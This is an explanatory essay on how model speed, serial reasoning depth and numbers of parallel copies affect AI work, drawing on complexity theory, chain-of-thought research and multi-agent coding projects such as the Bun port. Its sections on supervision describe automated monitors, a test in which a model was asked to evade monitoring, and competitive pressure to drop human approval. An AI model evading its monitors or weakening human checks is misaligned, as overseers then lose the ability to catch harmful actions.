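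In a contest won by whoever finishes first, speeding up both sides equally can change the winner. Suppose an attacker tries to exploit a flaw before a defender fixes it, and both use the same model. The minutes below are invented for illustration.

| | Model writing | Other delays | Total at standard speed | Total at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 60 | 5 | 65 | 11 |
| Defender | 40 | 20 | 60 | 24 |

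The defender wins at standard speed and loses when both models are ten times as fast, because the defender's other delays are longer. Defenders often have to test a fix and get approval before they install it, since a bad fix can cause an outage. An attacker can often skip these steps. Attackers have delays too, such as waiting for someone to open an infected file, so faster models won't always favour them.

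Access to models matters as well as their speed, because the defender can still win if the attacker doesn't have the fast model. OpenAI says Astra's abilities help defenders find weaknesses faster but also make those weaknesses easier to exploit. At its release, the public version of Astra could review and repair code but refused more advanced requests, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI planned to relax these limits for defenders.

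The defender could also win by cutting the other delays from 20 minutes to 5, for a total of 9 minutes. If human approval takes up much of those 20 minutes, competition creates a strong incentive to remove it.

### A supervisor's time to react

A person who only watches an agent and steps in when something goes wrong can fall behind, whereas a person who approves every action can't, because the agent has to wait. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median step took about 4.9 seconds of generation and 0.1 seconds of tool use. If someone needed ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop the agent, it would take about two more steps in that time. If generation became 14 times as fast, it would take about 22.

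Even at standard speed, an agent works faster than a supervisor can carefully read its output. The median step produces 214 tokens, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. The supervisor can skim or check only the commands, but has to leave most of the text unread. How risky this is depends on what the agent is doing. Twenty unwanted edits to a draft are easy to undo, but a single command can delete a database or send a confidential file to a stranger.

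One solution is for the agent to stop only at important decisions. OpenAI says that in Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, Astra makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits before decisions with serious consequences. This saves a lot of waiting, but it relies on the model to recognise which decisions are serious.

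Automated monitors can work closer to the agent's speed. OpenAI uses them to check Astra's reasoning and actions and to stop activity that may be unauthorised. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, an automatic reviewer lowered the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. In tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI also says the checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

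A human check takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time, which may tempt operators to drop it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and pauses once, for a minute, for a person to approve an irreversible action. The pause lengthens the job from about 500 seconds to 560 at the median step times, and from 45 seconds to 105 if generation is 14 times as fast. The fast agent then spends more than half its time waiting, but it still finishes in about a fifth of the time the slow agent takes with the same pause.

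## Which problems need step-by-step thinking

A thousand people can add up a million receipts far faster than one person, but they can't speed up a chess game in the same way, because nobody can choose the tenth move before seeing the ninth. The two tasks differ in serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. Extra copies of a model help with work that can happen side by side, but the chain takes less time only if its steps get faster. It is often hard to tell how deep a problem is, because some problems that look serial can be solved with a shorter chain.

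### A shortcut for a thousand lookups

Suppose a device is always in state A, B or C, and a fixed table gives its next state: A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to B. The obvious way to find its state after 1,000 steps is to use the table 1,000 times, and each lookup needs the result of the previous one.

But two steps can be combined into one without knowing where the device starts. The device goes from A to B and then to C, so a two-step table sends A to C. It also sends B to B and C to C. Combining the two-step table with itself gives a four-step table, then an eight-step one, and so on. Nine doublings reach 512 steps. Joining the tables for 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps takes five more combinations and gives a 1,000-step table, so 14 combinations replace 1,000 lookups.

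The trick also works if the device uses a different table at each step. 500 workers each combine two neighbouring tables, 250 workers combine the results in pairs, and so on until they finish after ten rounds. They do more work in total, because combining two tables takes a lookup for every possible state, which is manageable with three states but impractical with trillions.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can do this inside its layers. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the steps adds a fixed number of layers. Some tables need even fewer layers. For example, one layer can work out whether someone has flipped a switch an odd or even number of times by counting all the flips at once.

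In their experiments, transformers learned such shortcuts through ordinary training, but the shortcuts often failed on sequences of unfamiliar lengths. Training the models to write down the intermediate states made them more likely to use the slower step-by-step method. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the pairing method as parallel divide and conquer, and leaves open the question of when training favours one method over another.

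### Rule 110

Rule 110 is also a small table applied again and again, but it has no known general shortcut. It updates a row of cells, each on or off. A cell is on in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are on. The task is to predict one cell after 1,000 rows.

Extra workers can update all the cells in a row at once, but they still have to go through the rows in order. Combining steps soon requires too large a table. A cell's value depends on five cells two rows earlier, so a two-step table has 32 entries. A ten-step table covers 21 cells and has about two million entries, and a hundred-step table would have about 3 × 10^60. The device above had only three possible states, whereas the state here is the whole pattern of cells.

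Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row, and this is a stronger reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists than the failure of one trick. Such a shortcut would also give a shortcut for every program that an ordinary computer can run in a reasonable time, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Some starting rows still have shortcuts, such as a row with every cell off, which never changes.

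### Circuits and complexity classes

Computer scientists make the distinction precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates. An AND gate is on if all its inputs are on, an OR gate is on if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so size measures the total work and depth measures how long the work takes if any number of gates can run at once.

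Complexity classes group problems by how much computation they need as the input gets longer:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The circuits may also use majority gates, which are on if more than half their inputs are on. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0.
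- **TC** also allows the depth to grow, but only as fast as some power of the logarithm of the input's length.
- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.
- **P-complete** problems are the problems in P that seem hardest to split among workers. Every problem in P can be translated cheaply into any one of them, so a fast parallel method for one would give a fast parallel method for all of P.

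The standard P-complete problem is to work out the output of a circuit from a diagram of its gates and the values of its inputs. Evaluating each gate is trivial, but it first requires the outputs of the gates that feed it.

| Problem | Time needed with unlimited workers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a switch was flipped an odd number of times | The same for any number of flips | TC0 |
| Following lookup tables with a fixed number of states | Grows with the logarithm of the number of steps | TC, and for some tables probably not TC0 |
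| Predicting Rule 110, or the output of a circuit | No general method known that is much faster than going step by step | P-complete, and probably not in TC |

### A single pass has a fixed depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the depth of a forward pass doesn't grow with the prompt. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can solve only problems in TC0 if the network's numbers have limited precision. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results support the same conclusion.

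Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit for networks that round every sum to a fixed number of digits. For long enough inputs, such a network can't determine in a single pass whether a count is odd or even. The one-layer solution to the switch problem avoids this limit by using more digits for longer inputs.

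These limits apply as inputs grow without bound, and the 80 layers of a model such as Llama 2 70B may be enough for the inputs real models receive. Combining lookup tables in pairs takes ten rounds for 1,000 steps and 20 for a million, so it could fit into one pass of a large model. The theorems also describe what a network could do with ideal weights, which training may not find. A model's failure on a short puzzle is therefore more likely to come from its training than from the limits of TC0.

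### What chain of thought adds

Chain of thought removes this fixed limit on depth. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the output of any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for the value of each gate. For each token, attention looks up the gate's two input values, and the feedforward step combines them.

Suppose the first input is off and the second is on. Gate 3 reverses the first input, and gate 4 is on if both the second input and gate 3 are on. The model writes "on" for gate 3, reads it back, and writes "on" for gate 4. With 10,000 gates in a row, it would need 10,000 tokens but no extra layers.

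Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of a model's chain of thought affects what it can do. The examples below leave out constant factors, which could be large, and assume a flagship model's speed of 66 tokens per second.

| Growth of the chain with the input | Tokens for a 1,000-token input | Writing time | What the model can solve |
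|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 | None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | 0.2 seconds | At most slightly more |
| Linear | About 1,000 | 15 seconds | Includes following any lookup table with a fixed number of states |
| Quadratic | About 1 million | 4.2 hours | Includes finding whether a network of one-way links connects two points |
| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Varies | Exactly the problems in P |

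Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem that a chain of logarithmic length would help with. They also proved that a chain of t tokens can carry out t steps of a simple computer, but that on an input of n tokens it can't do the work of much more than t² + n² steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) quotes the same bounds. A short chain therefore can't replace an extremely long computation.

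The proofs use an idealised form of attention and don't show that a model would learn these methods. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on four problems. One was to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, which a fixed-depth pass probably can't do when the series is long. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With one, even models with few layers did well. The results were similar for evaluating circuits and for repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder.

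Li and colleagues tested whether the chain helped only by giving the models more information during training. They trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These models did worse on all three serial problems, and the gap was largest for models with few layers. On a fourth problem, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, shallow models did fairly well without a chain, as the theory predicts for a problem in TC0.

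Repeating a model's layers also adds depth. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as chain of thought uses steps. With only a logarithmic number of repetitions, they can do strictly more. Looping may therefore reduce the number of steps, but each repetition still has to wait for the one before.

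### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that serial depth also matters for practical problems. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Their examples are cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many interacting bodies, decisions made in sequence, and mathematical questions.

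The support for these examples varies. The case for moving bodies is strong, because idealised billiard balls that bounce off each other and off walls can simulate any computer, so predicting their positions accurately is at least as hard as running an arbitrary program. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that for some decision problems, no parallel method can reliably choose even approximately well. They built these problems by putting a P-complete question about circuits inside a choice between two options, so the proof doesn't show how often such decisions come up in real life.

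The argument that mathematics needs step-by-step thinking rests mostly on an analogy with evaluating a circuit. Solving a school word problem means calculating a series of quantities, some of which depend on earlier ones. But a typical school problem has only a few steps, which a model with a fixed number of layers might handle in one pass. The evidence that harder mathematics needs long chains of reasoning has to come from experiments.

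All of this assumes that TC is strictly smaller than P. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it, and if it were false, there would be no inherently serial problems in P. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also point out two practical limits:

- The theory concerns the worst cases. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most of the cases people meet have a parallel solution.
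- An approximate answer may be good enough and much easier to split. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule.

They add that for problems outside P, the main obstacle is usually the enormous amount of work rather than its order.

### Why diffusion steps may add little depth

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model's passes don't add serial depth the way chain of thought does, even though they run in order. If the network that performs each pass, called the backbone, is limited to TC0, the whole model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, even with unlimited passes.

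The proof relies on the fact that the number of passes a diffusion model needs to settle on an answer depends on how varied the possible answers are, not on how hard the question is. If that variety doesn't grow with the size of the problem, some fixed number of passes gets close enough for every question. Since each pass has a fixed depth, the total depth is also fixed. Running many copies in parallel and taking a majority vote removes the remaining randomness and adds only a fixed amount of depth.

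Results from diffusion models fit this. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite an image generator that stopped improving after about 300 steps and a language model that did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem doesn't show that diffusion language models can't reason. It requires a backbone that has learned its standard training task well, and it doesn't cover answers that become more varied as problems grow, so it may not apply to a language model that writes long solutions. A diffusion model that finishes one block of text before starting the next also seems to regain serial depth, because each block can build on the previous one.

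Speeds in tokens per second may exaggerate how quickly diffusion models can work through a chain of dependent steps. If Mercury Coder Mini averages eight tokens per pass at its reported 1,109 tokens per second, it makes about 139 passes per second. That is only about twice as many as a flagship model that writes 66 tokens per second at one token per pass.

### Experiments that favour one long chain

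A model can use its token budget for one long chain of thought or several shorter ones. Majority voting, the usual way to choose an answer from several chains, takes the most common one. At 66 tokens per second, a single chain of 16,000 tokens takes about four minutes, while 16 chains of 1,000 tokens can run side by side in 15 seconds. To finish as quickly, the single chain would have to run at over 1,000 tokens per second. The shorter chains may, however, lose some accuracy.

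Without enough step-by-step thinking, language models can do no better than guessing on problems with a long chain of dependent steps. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gave models a shuffled list of links between numbered points and asked which of two endpoints was connected to a starting point. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths of equal length. Assuming that a model explores the links by looking up one point's neighbours at a time, the paper proves that a model is right exactly 50% of the time if it makes fewer than about half as many lookups as each path has links.

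Voting can't improve on this, because even a thousand random guesses contain no information about the answer. But if each chain were right 60% of the time, a vote among 25 independent chains would be right about 85% of the time.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained small transformers on a harder version with a series of junctions, where wrong turns are possible. A model trained to write out its whole search, including the dead ends, solved every problem with five stages. A model trained to write only a path to the endpoint found a valid one 11% of the time, and a model trained to write only the shortest path almost never did. Guessing at every junction finds the shortest path about once in 768 tries, so it would take nearly 1,800 tries to have a 90% chance of finding it.

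Three open models with about 32 billion weights (Qwen3-32B, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek's R1) showed a similar pattern. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their plan, and voting helped only beyond that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues are less clear about how to use a larger budget. In their small models, lengthening the chain always used tokens more efficiently than adding chains, but they say in their discussion that adding chains becomes more efficient once the chains are long enough.

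Longer chains have also done better on more ordinary tests. *L1* (2025), which trains models to control the length of their reasoning, found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same number of tokens on four sets of mathematics problems. Voting still helped, in some cases by more than 10%. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared voting with chains that build on earlier attempts, using five open models and three reasoning tests. The sequential method did better in 95.6% of the configurations, with gains in accuracy of up to 46.7%.

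*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how reliably models carry out long sequences of steps. Gemma3 12B improved substantially when it reasoned before each answer. It improved only slightly when it used the same number of tokens to produce several answers without reasoning and took a vote among them. This fits the theory well, since the task is mostly tracking a changing result.

### Experiments that favour several shorter chains

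Other experiments found that long chains waste tokens or make answers worse. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), models had a budget of 16,000 tokens. Splitting it among parallel chains made them about 22% more accurate than repeatedly prompting one chain to continue, and about 47% more accurate than forcing one chain to a set length. Both alternatives are weak baselines because they push a model past the point where it would normally stop. The parallel method gained 10.1% over ordinary reasoning, where the model stops on its own.

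Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 answers to each question with four open reasoning models. They compared the answer that had the shortest chain with the one that had the longest and one picked at random. The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions and excludes chains that hit the limit of about 33,000 tokens.

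| Model | Shortest chain: tokens, accuracy | Random chain: tokens, accuracy | Longest chain: tokens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 7,083, 63.4% | 12,270, 47.7% | 19,098, 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5,791, 60.0% | 11,218, 55.5% | 19,233, 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 10,109, 71.1% | 14,685, 68.9% | 21,867, 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, 670B | 12,750, 83.3% | 18,954, 78.2% | 24,615, 58.9% |

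A long chain often seems to mean that the model has gone wrong, since the shorter chains backtracked less. But harder questions still needed longer chains on average, so the results don't show that cutting a chain off early would help. They show that when a model generates several chains for the same question, the first to finish is usually a good choice, though on one of the competitions QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with its shortest chains and 72.3% with random ones.

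Stopping at the first finished chain also saves time. Based on the averages in the table, the shortest of 20 chains finishes 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as a typical one, so running extra copies shortens the wait about as much as a modest increase in serial speed would. Hassid and colleagues recommend a compromise: start several chains, stop them all when three have finished, and take a vote among those three. This beat ordinary majority voting at every compute budget they tested and was up to 33% faster.

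*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) goes further and has models skip their long reasoning. Generating many direct answers in parallel and using a method to choose the best was more accurate than generating one answer with full reasoning, and took much less time. This comparison is based on waiting time rather than tokens, so it is most relevant to users who need an answer quickly and have enough chips to run many attempts at once.

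*ParaThinker* (2025) trains a model to follow several chains of reasoning in parallel and combine them into a single answer. This method was 4.3% more accurate than majority voting with a model of 1.5 billion weights, and 2.0% more accurate with one of 7 billion. An ordinary chain stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, while ParaThinker kept improving when given more tokens. The gain over voting is small, but it suggests that a wrong attempt can contain useful steps that voting discards.

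The two groups of results conflict less than they seem, because "short" means different things in each. Mirtaheri and colleagues' models failed with chains shorter than about 1,000 tokens, while the shortest chains in Hassid and colleagues' tests averaged 6,000 to 13,000. How a chain gets longer also matters. Sharma and Chopra's models used the extra tokens to improve an earlier attempt, whereas forcing a model to continue may lead it to abandon a correct answer. All these experiments used open models that are weaker than today's leading models. A stronger model may waste fewer tokens, which would move the point where a second chain helps more than a longer one.

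### Matching the method to the task

Long chains of reasoning are most useful when each step needs the exact result of the one before. Examples include tracing how a program's variables change, following a trail of references through many documents, and working out the consequences of a plan. Such a task requires a minimum number of steps, and a thousand copies of a model that each stop before reaching that number may do no better than one. Only generating the steps faster or using a better method can shorten the wait.

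Several shorter chains are more useful when the hard part is finding the right approach. This is often true in competition mathematics, where one attempt may reach the key idea while another spends 20,000 tokens on a dead end. There must also be a way to choose the best attempt. Voting works for a numerical answer, and a test program can check code, but neither can easily choose between ten essays. Many difficult tasks require both several attempts and a long chain. A mathematician may try several ideas for a proof and then need a long, careful argument to complete the one that works.

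An ordinary program is often better suited to a long chain of simple steps. After 1,000 rows of Rule 110, about a million cell values can affect a single cell. A model that wrote one token for each value would need over four hours at 66 tokens per second, but it could instead write a short program that a laptop would run in well under a second. A model's own serial speed therefore matters most when each step depends on the last and requires judgement, as in revising an argument after each new objection.

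## How speed, number of copies and quality combine

A developer with a fixed number of chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. The better choice depends on how much each extra copy adds. In most experiments so far, the benefit has grown much more slowly than the number of copies, although extra copies have done very well on a few large programming projects.

### Counting the copies

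The number of copies a system can run is its throughput divided by the serial speed of each stream:

copies = throughput ÷ serial speed

Epoch AI estimates that, with 8,000-token prompts, the world's Blackwell servers at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second. That is equivalent to about 330 million copies of Kimi K2.6, each writing 60 tokens per second. With 128,000-token prompts, the number of copies falls to about 8 million.

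Because a fast copy does more work than a slow one, Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast counted years of work at human speed rather than copies. He asked how much text a developer could generate with the computation it had used to train its model. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and a forward pass, which produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10^11, so the same computation would produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens. At 500 tokens per minute, the rate he used for human thinking, that is about 3,400 years of non-stop thinking.

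For 2030, Steinhardt expected training to take about 10^28 operations, 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. Under a standard rule for efficient training, a model's size should grow with the square root of its training computation. Each token therefore takes about 180 times as much computation, and the number of tokens also grows about 180-fold. GPT-3 was four times as large as it should have been under this rule, which adds another factor of four and gives 2.5 million years. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million because developers might run short of training text. He put the middle half of the possibilities at 0.4 to 10 million years.

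The more chips a developer has, the faster it could get through 1.8 million years of work. If training takes 1.2 years, which Steinhardt treated as an upper limit, the chips used for training could then run 1.5 million copies at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed. Either way, the work would take another 1.2 years. Steinhardt also wrote that 1.8 million copies at five times human speed would finish in 2.4 months. That is correct, but it would require six times as many chips.

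His figure for faster copies seems to be a mistake. He wrote that the developer could instead do 360,000 years of work in three days, at 125 times human speed. Under his own rule, making each copy 25 times as fast cuts total throughput to a fifth, so the chips that run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could run only 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. Those copies would do 14,400 years of work in three days, and would need 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

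Rose Hadshar converted these amounts into numbers of human workers. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so it would take about 40 million people to do 1.8 million years of non-stop work in 2.4 months. That is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and almost as many as Germany's labour force. The chips from the training run alone would provide the equivalent of about 6.6 million people.

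Steinhardt's estimate of the number of copies still looks reasonable. His figures imply about 2 × 10^13 operations per token, about 330 times as many as Kimi K2.6 needs. If throughput fell in proportion to the extra operations, the Blackwell servers of 2025 could have run about 7 million copies of his 2030 model at human speed. One developer might well be able to run 1.5 million copies by 2030.

Hadshar's comparison is less informative about what the copies would achieve. Forty million people can clear a lot of rubble in ten weeks, but if they were doing science, many would repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results, so they wouldn't necessarily each get ten weeks' worth done.

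### A simple model

Economists often describe this loss with a power law. If N copies each work at speed s, then

output = s × N^λ

where λ is the parallelization penalty. With λ = 1, doubling the number of copies doubles output. With a lower λ, it adds less, while doubling the speed of every copy still doubles output. The speed here is how fast a copy gets through its work, including the time it waits for tools, so it may rise by less than tokens per second.

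| λ | Output of 50 copies, compared with one | Output of 1,000 copies, compared with one | Copies needed to match one copy at 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 251 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 63 | 46 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 16 | 316 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 4 | 100,000 |

With λ = 0.4, having fifty times as many workers helps about as much as making each worker five times as fast. One participant in a debate about automated AI research chose this value because it was around the harshest penalty they had heard of, and they believed it came from studies of software engineering. They added that AI systems might coordinate better than people, which would raise λ. Another participant expected the work of managing and merging results to grow faster than the number of research groups, which would lower λ.

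The formula is convenient but crude, because it assumes that λ stays the same however many copies there are and that output never stops growing. The economist Philip Trammell argues that there is a limit to what parallel research can achieve. If he is right, the formula overestimates the output of very large numbers of copies.

### When speed is worth buying

The formula also gives a rough test of whether a customer with a fixed budget should pay for speed. The test below is a simple calculation, not a published result.

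Suppose running a model k times as fast raises the cost per token k^a times. The budget then buys 1 ÷ k^a times as many tokens per second. Each copy also uses k times as many tokens per second, so the number of copies falls by a factor of k^(1 + a). Output changes by a factor of

k × (1 ÷ k^(1 + a))^λ = k^(1 − λ × (1 + a))

This is above 1 when λ is below 1 ÷ (1 + a). When the cost rises more steeply with speed, extra copies have to add less for speed to be the better thing to buy.

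Anthropic's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed. It originally cost six times the standard price, which makes a about 1.96, so fast mode raises output on a fixed budget only if λ is below 0.34. At twice the standard price, a is about 0.76 and the threshold rises to 0.57. A budget that pays for 1,000 standard copies pays for 67 fast copies at the higher price or 200 at the lower one. If λ is 0.4, the 67 fast copies produce 15% less than the 1,000 standard copies, and the 200 produce 31% more.

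| Way of going faster | Speed | Price or cost per token | Speed pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's rule | 25× | 5× | 0.67 |
| SemiAnalysis's tests of a B300 chip | 6.7× | 3.7× | 0.59 |
| Anthropic fast mode at the lower price | 2.5× | 2× | 0.57 |
| OpenAI Ultrafast, GPT-6 Astra | 6× | 6× | 0.50 |
| SemiAnalysis's tests from 25 to 260 tokens per second | 10.4× | 30× | 0.41 |
| Anthropic fast mode at the original price | 2.5× | 6× | 0.34 |

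Prices differ from costs because they include profit and depend on how much customers are willing to pay. The cost of running fast mode probably didn't fall as quickly as its price. A company that runs its own models should use its own costs, which outsiders don't know. The advertised speeds are also maximums, so the thresholds for the commercial services make speed look somewhat more valuable than it is.

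The test also assumes that the customer wants the most output per month. Someone who needs one answer by this afternoon may pay for speed even if λ is close to 1.

### What extra agents add in experiments

Amdahl's law limits how much a team can speed up a job, even if coordination takes no time. If 90% of a job can run in parallel, five agents can finish it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and 50 agents at most 8.5 times as fast. These speedups correspond to λ = 0.79 for five agents and 0.55 for 50, so an estimate of λ from a small team will probably be too high for a large one.

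Real teams tend to do worse than this limit. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five identical agents on 20 small programming tasks, using three models and varying how many of the tasks depended on earlier ones. When the tasks were assigned in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When 18 of the 20 tasks were independent, the median was 2.19, which corresponds to λ = 0.71 for a team of three and 0.49 for a team of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to Amdahl's limit on these tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it.

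Teams that had to divide up the work themselves were slower than a single agent, with a median speed-up of 0.88. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started tasks before earlier ones were ready. Their code failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 when tasks were assigned in advance. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens without getting any faster. Their one advantage was that other agents could take over when one was slow.

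Teams that finish sooner can also use many more tokens. On the most serial tasks, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent to finish 1.13 times as fast. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, as one would expect if every agent reads what all the others write. Performance rose at first, then peaked and fell as agents repeated each other or argued for conflicting answers. The formula s × N^λ can't describe this decline because its output always grows with N.

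Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked whether a team gives better answers than one agent with the same computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change in score when a team replaces one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
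| Office work with many tools | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing bugs in software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, several agents could check separate sources in parallel, while a single agent ran out of steps before covering them all. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes only a few sequential steps. There, teams of agents invented extra jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and spent their budget on messages about these jobs.

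Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. Better models might therefore gain less from teamwork on any given task, though people will give them harder ones. The 45% figure is only a rule of thumb, since the statistical model behind it explains just 37% of the variation in scores. Every team also had to share one agent's budget, so a negative result means that one agent used the same computation better, not that extra copies on extra chips would reduce output.

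A single agent may be able to get some of the benefit of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turned the roles in a team into a library of skills for one agent. The single agent did about as well as the team, with far fewer tokens and less delay, until the library contained too many skills that were easy to confuse.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) suggests adding an efficiency factor to Amdahl's law, because agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the signals between processors. It offers this as a heuristic and doesn't measure the factor. But its advice fits the experiments: dividing a task better and reducing coordination overhead should usually help more than adding agents.

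### Large projects with many agents

Cursor, which makes programming software, had the same problems with larger teams. Its agents used a shared file to claim tasks, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. That implies a λ between 0.23 and 0.37, which is low enough to make fast mode worth buying at its later price and nearly low enough at its original price.

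Cursor then gave its agents fixed roles. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. Hundreds of agents could then work on one project and write over a million lines of code. One such swarm built a web browser in a week without human help. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*). The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of what the agents achieved, but they clearly no longer spent most of their time waiting for a lock.

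Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the work took two weeks, and the programs the compiler produces run less efficiently than those from a standard compiler with its optimisations turned off. The slides also include a warning that a single dependency can block all sixteen agents at once.

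### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of many copies doing useful work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the kinds of memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days in May 2026. He used about 50 automated workflows, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak, and the work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices.

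The first attempt at the full translation went wrong within two minutes because copies working in the same folder used version-control commands that hid or discarded each other's changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies into four groups of 16, each with its own folder. Within a group, one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The copies still shared one machine, and one slow file search could freeze its disk for minutes.

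Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the agents were 33 times as fast as the team. The formula gives that result if each copy worked about 10 times as fast as an engineer and λ were 0.4, or about 3 times as fast and λ were 0.8. Both are believable, so we can't tell from this project how large the penalty is. The one-year estimate is also a guess by someone who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

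The most easily divided parts of the job took little of the time. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies translated the files in about two days and fixed the resulting compiler errors in about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to run and pass its tests on six platforms.

The copies also spent most of their time not writing. They produced 690 million tokens in 11 days, or a combined 726 per second. If 64 copies ran throughout, each averaged 11 tokens per second, about a fifth of a flagship model's normal speed. The same calculation for the compiler gives 7 tokens per second for each of the 16 agents. Some copies were probably idle for long periods, and the others had to read code and wait for tools. A model that wrote ten times as fast would have finished sooner, but it would still have needed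 much more than a tenth of the time.

Migrating Bun was also unusually well suited to many copies working at once. The old code showed what each new file had to do, and the tests included over a million checks of whether the new code worked. Anthropic says its developers used similar methods to migrate 10 other code packages in a month. A team that has to decide what to build would have less work to divide up at the start, and its members would more often have to wait for each other's decisions.

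### Identical copies

Copies of one model have advantages over human teams. A company can start a thousand of them in minutes without hiring or training anyone. If further training improves one copy, the company can give all the others the same improvement at once. Copies should also interpret a written instruction in much the same way.

But copies with identical weights can have different information, because each works from its own text. A copy has no information about what another did a minute ago unless its text includes it. The agents in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments were identical and still overwrote each other's files, as did the copies working on Bun. A clear division of labour made much more difference than similarity did.

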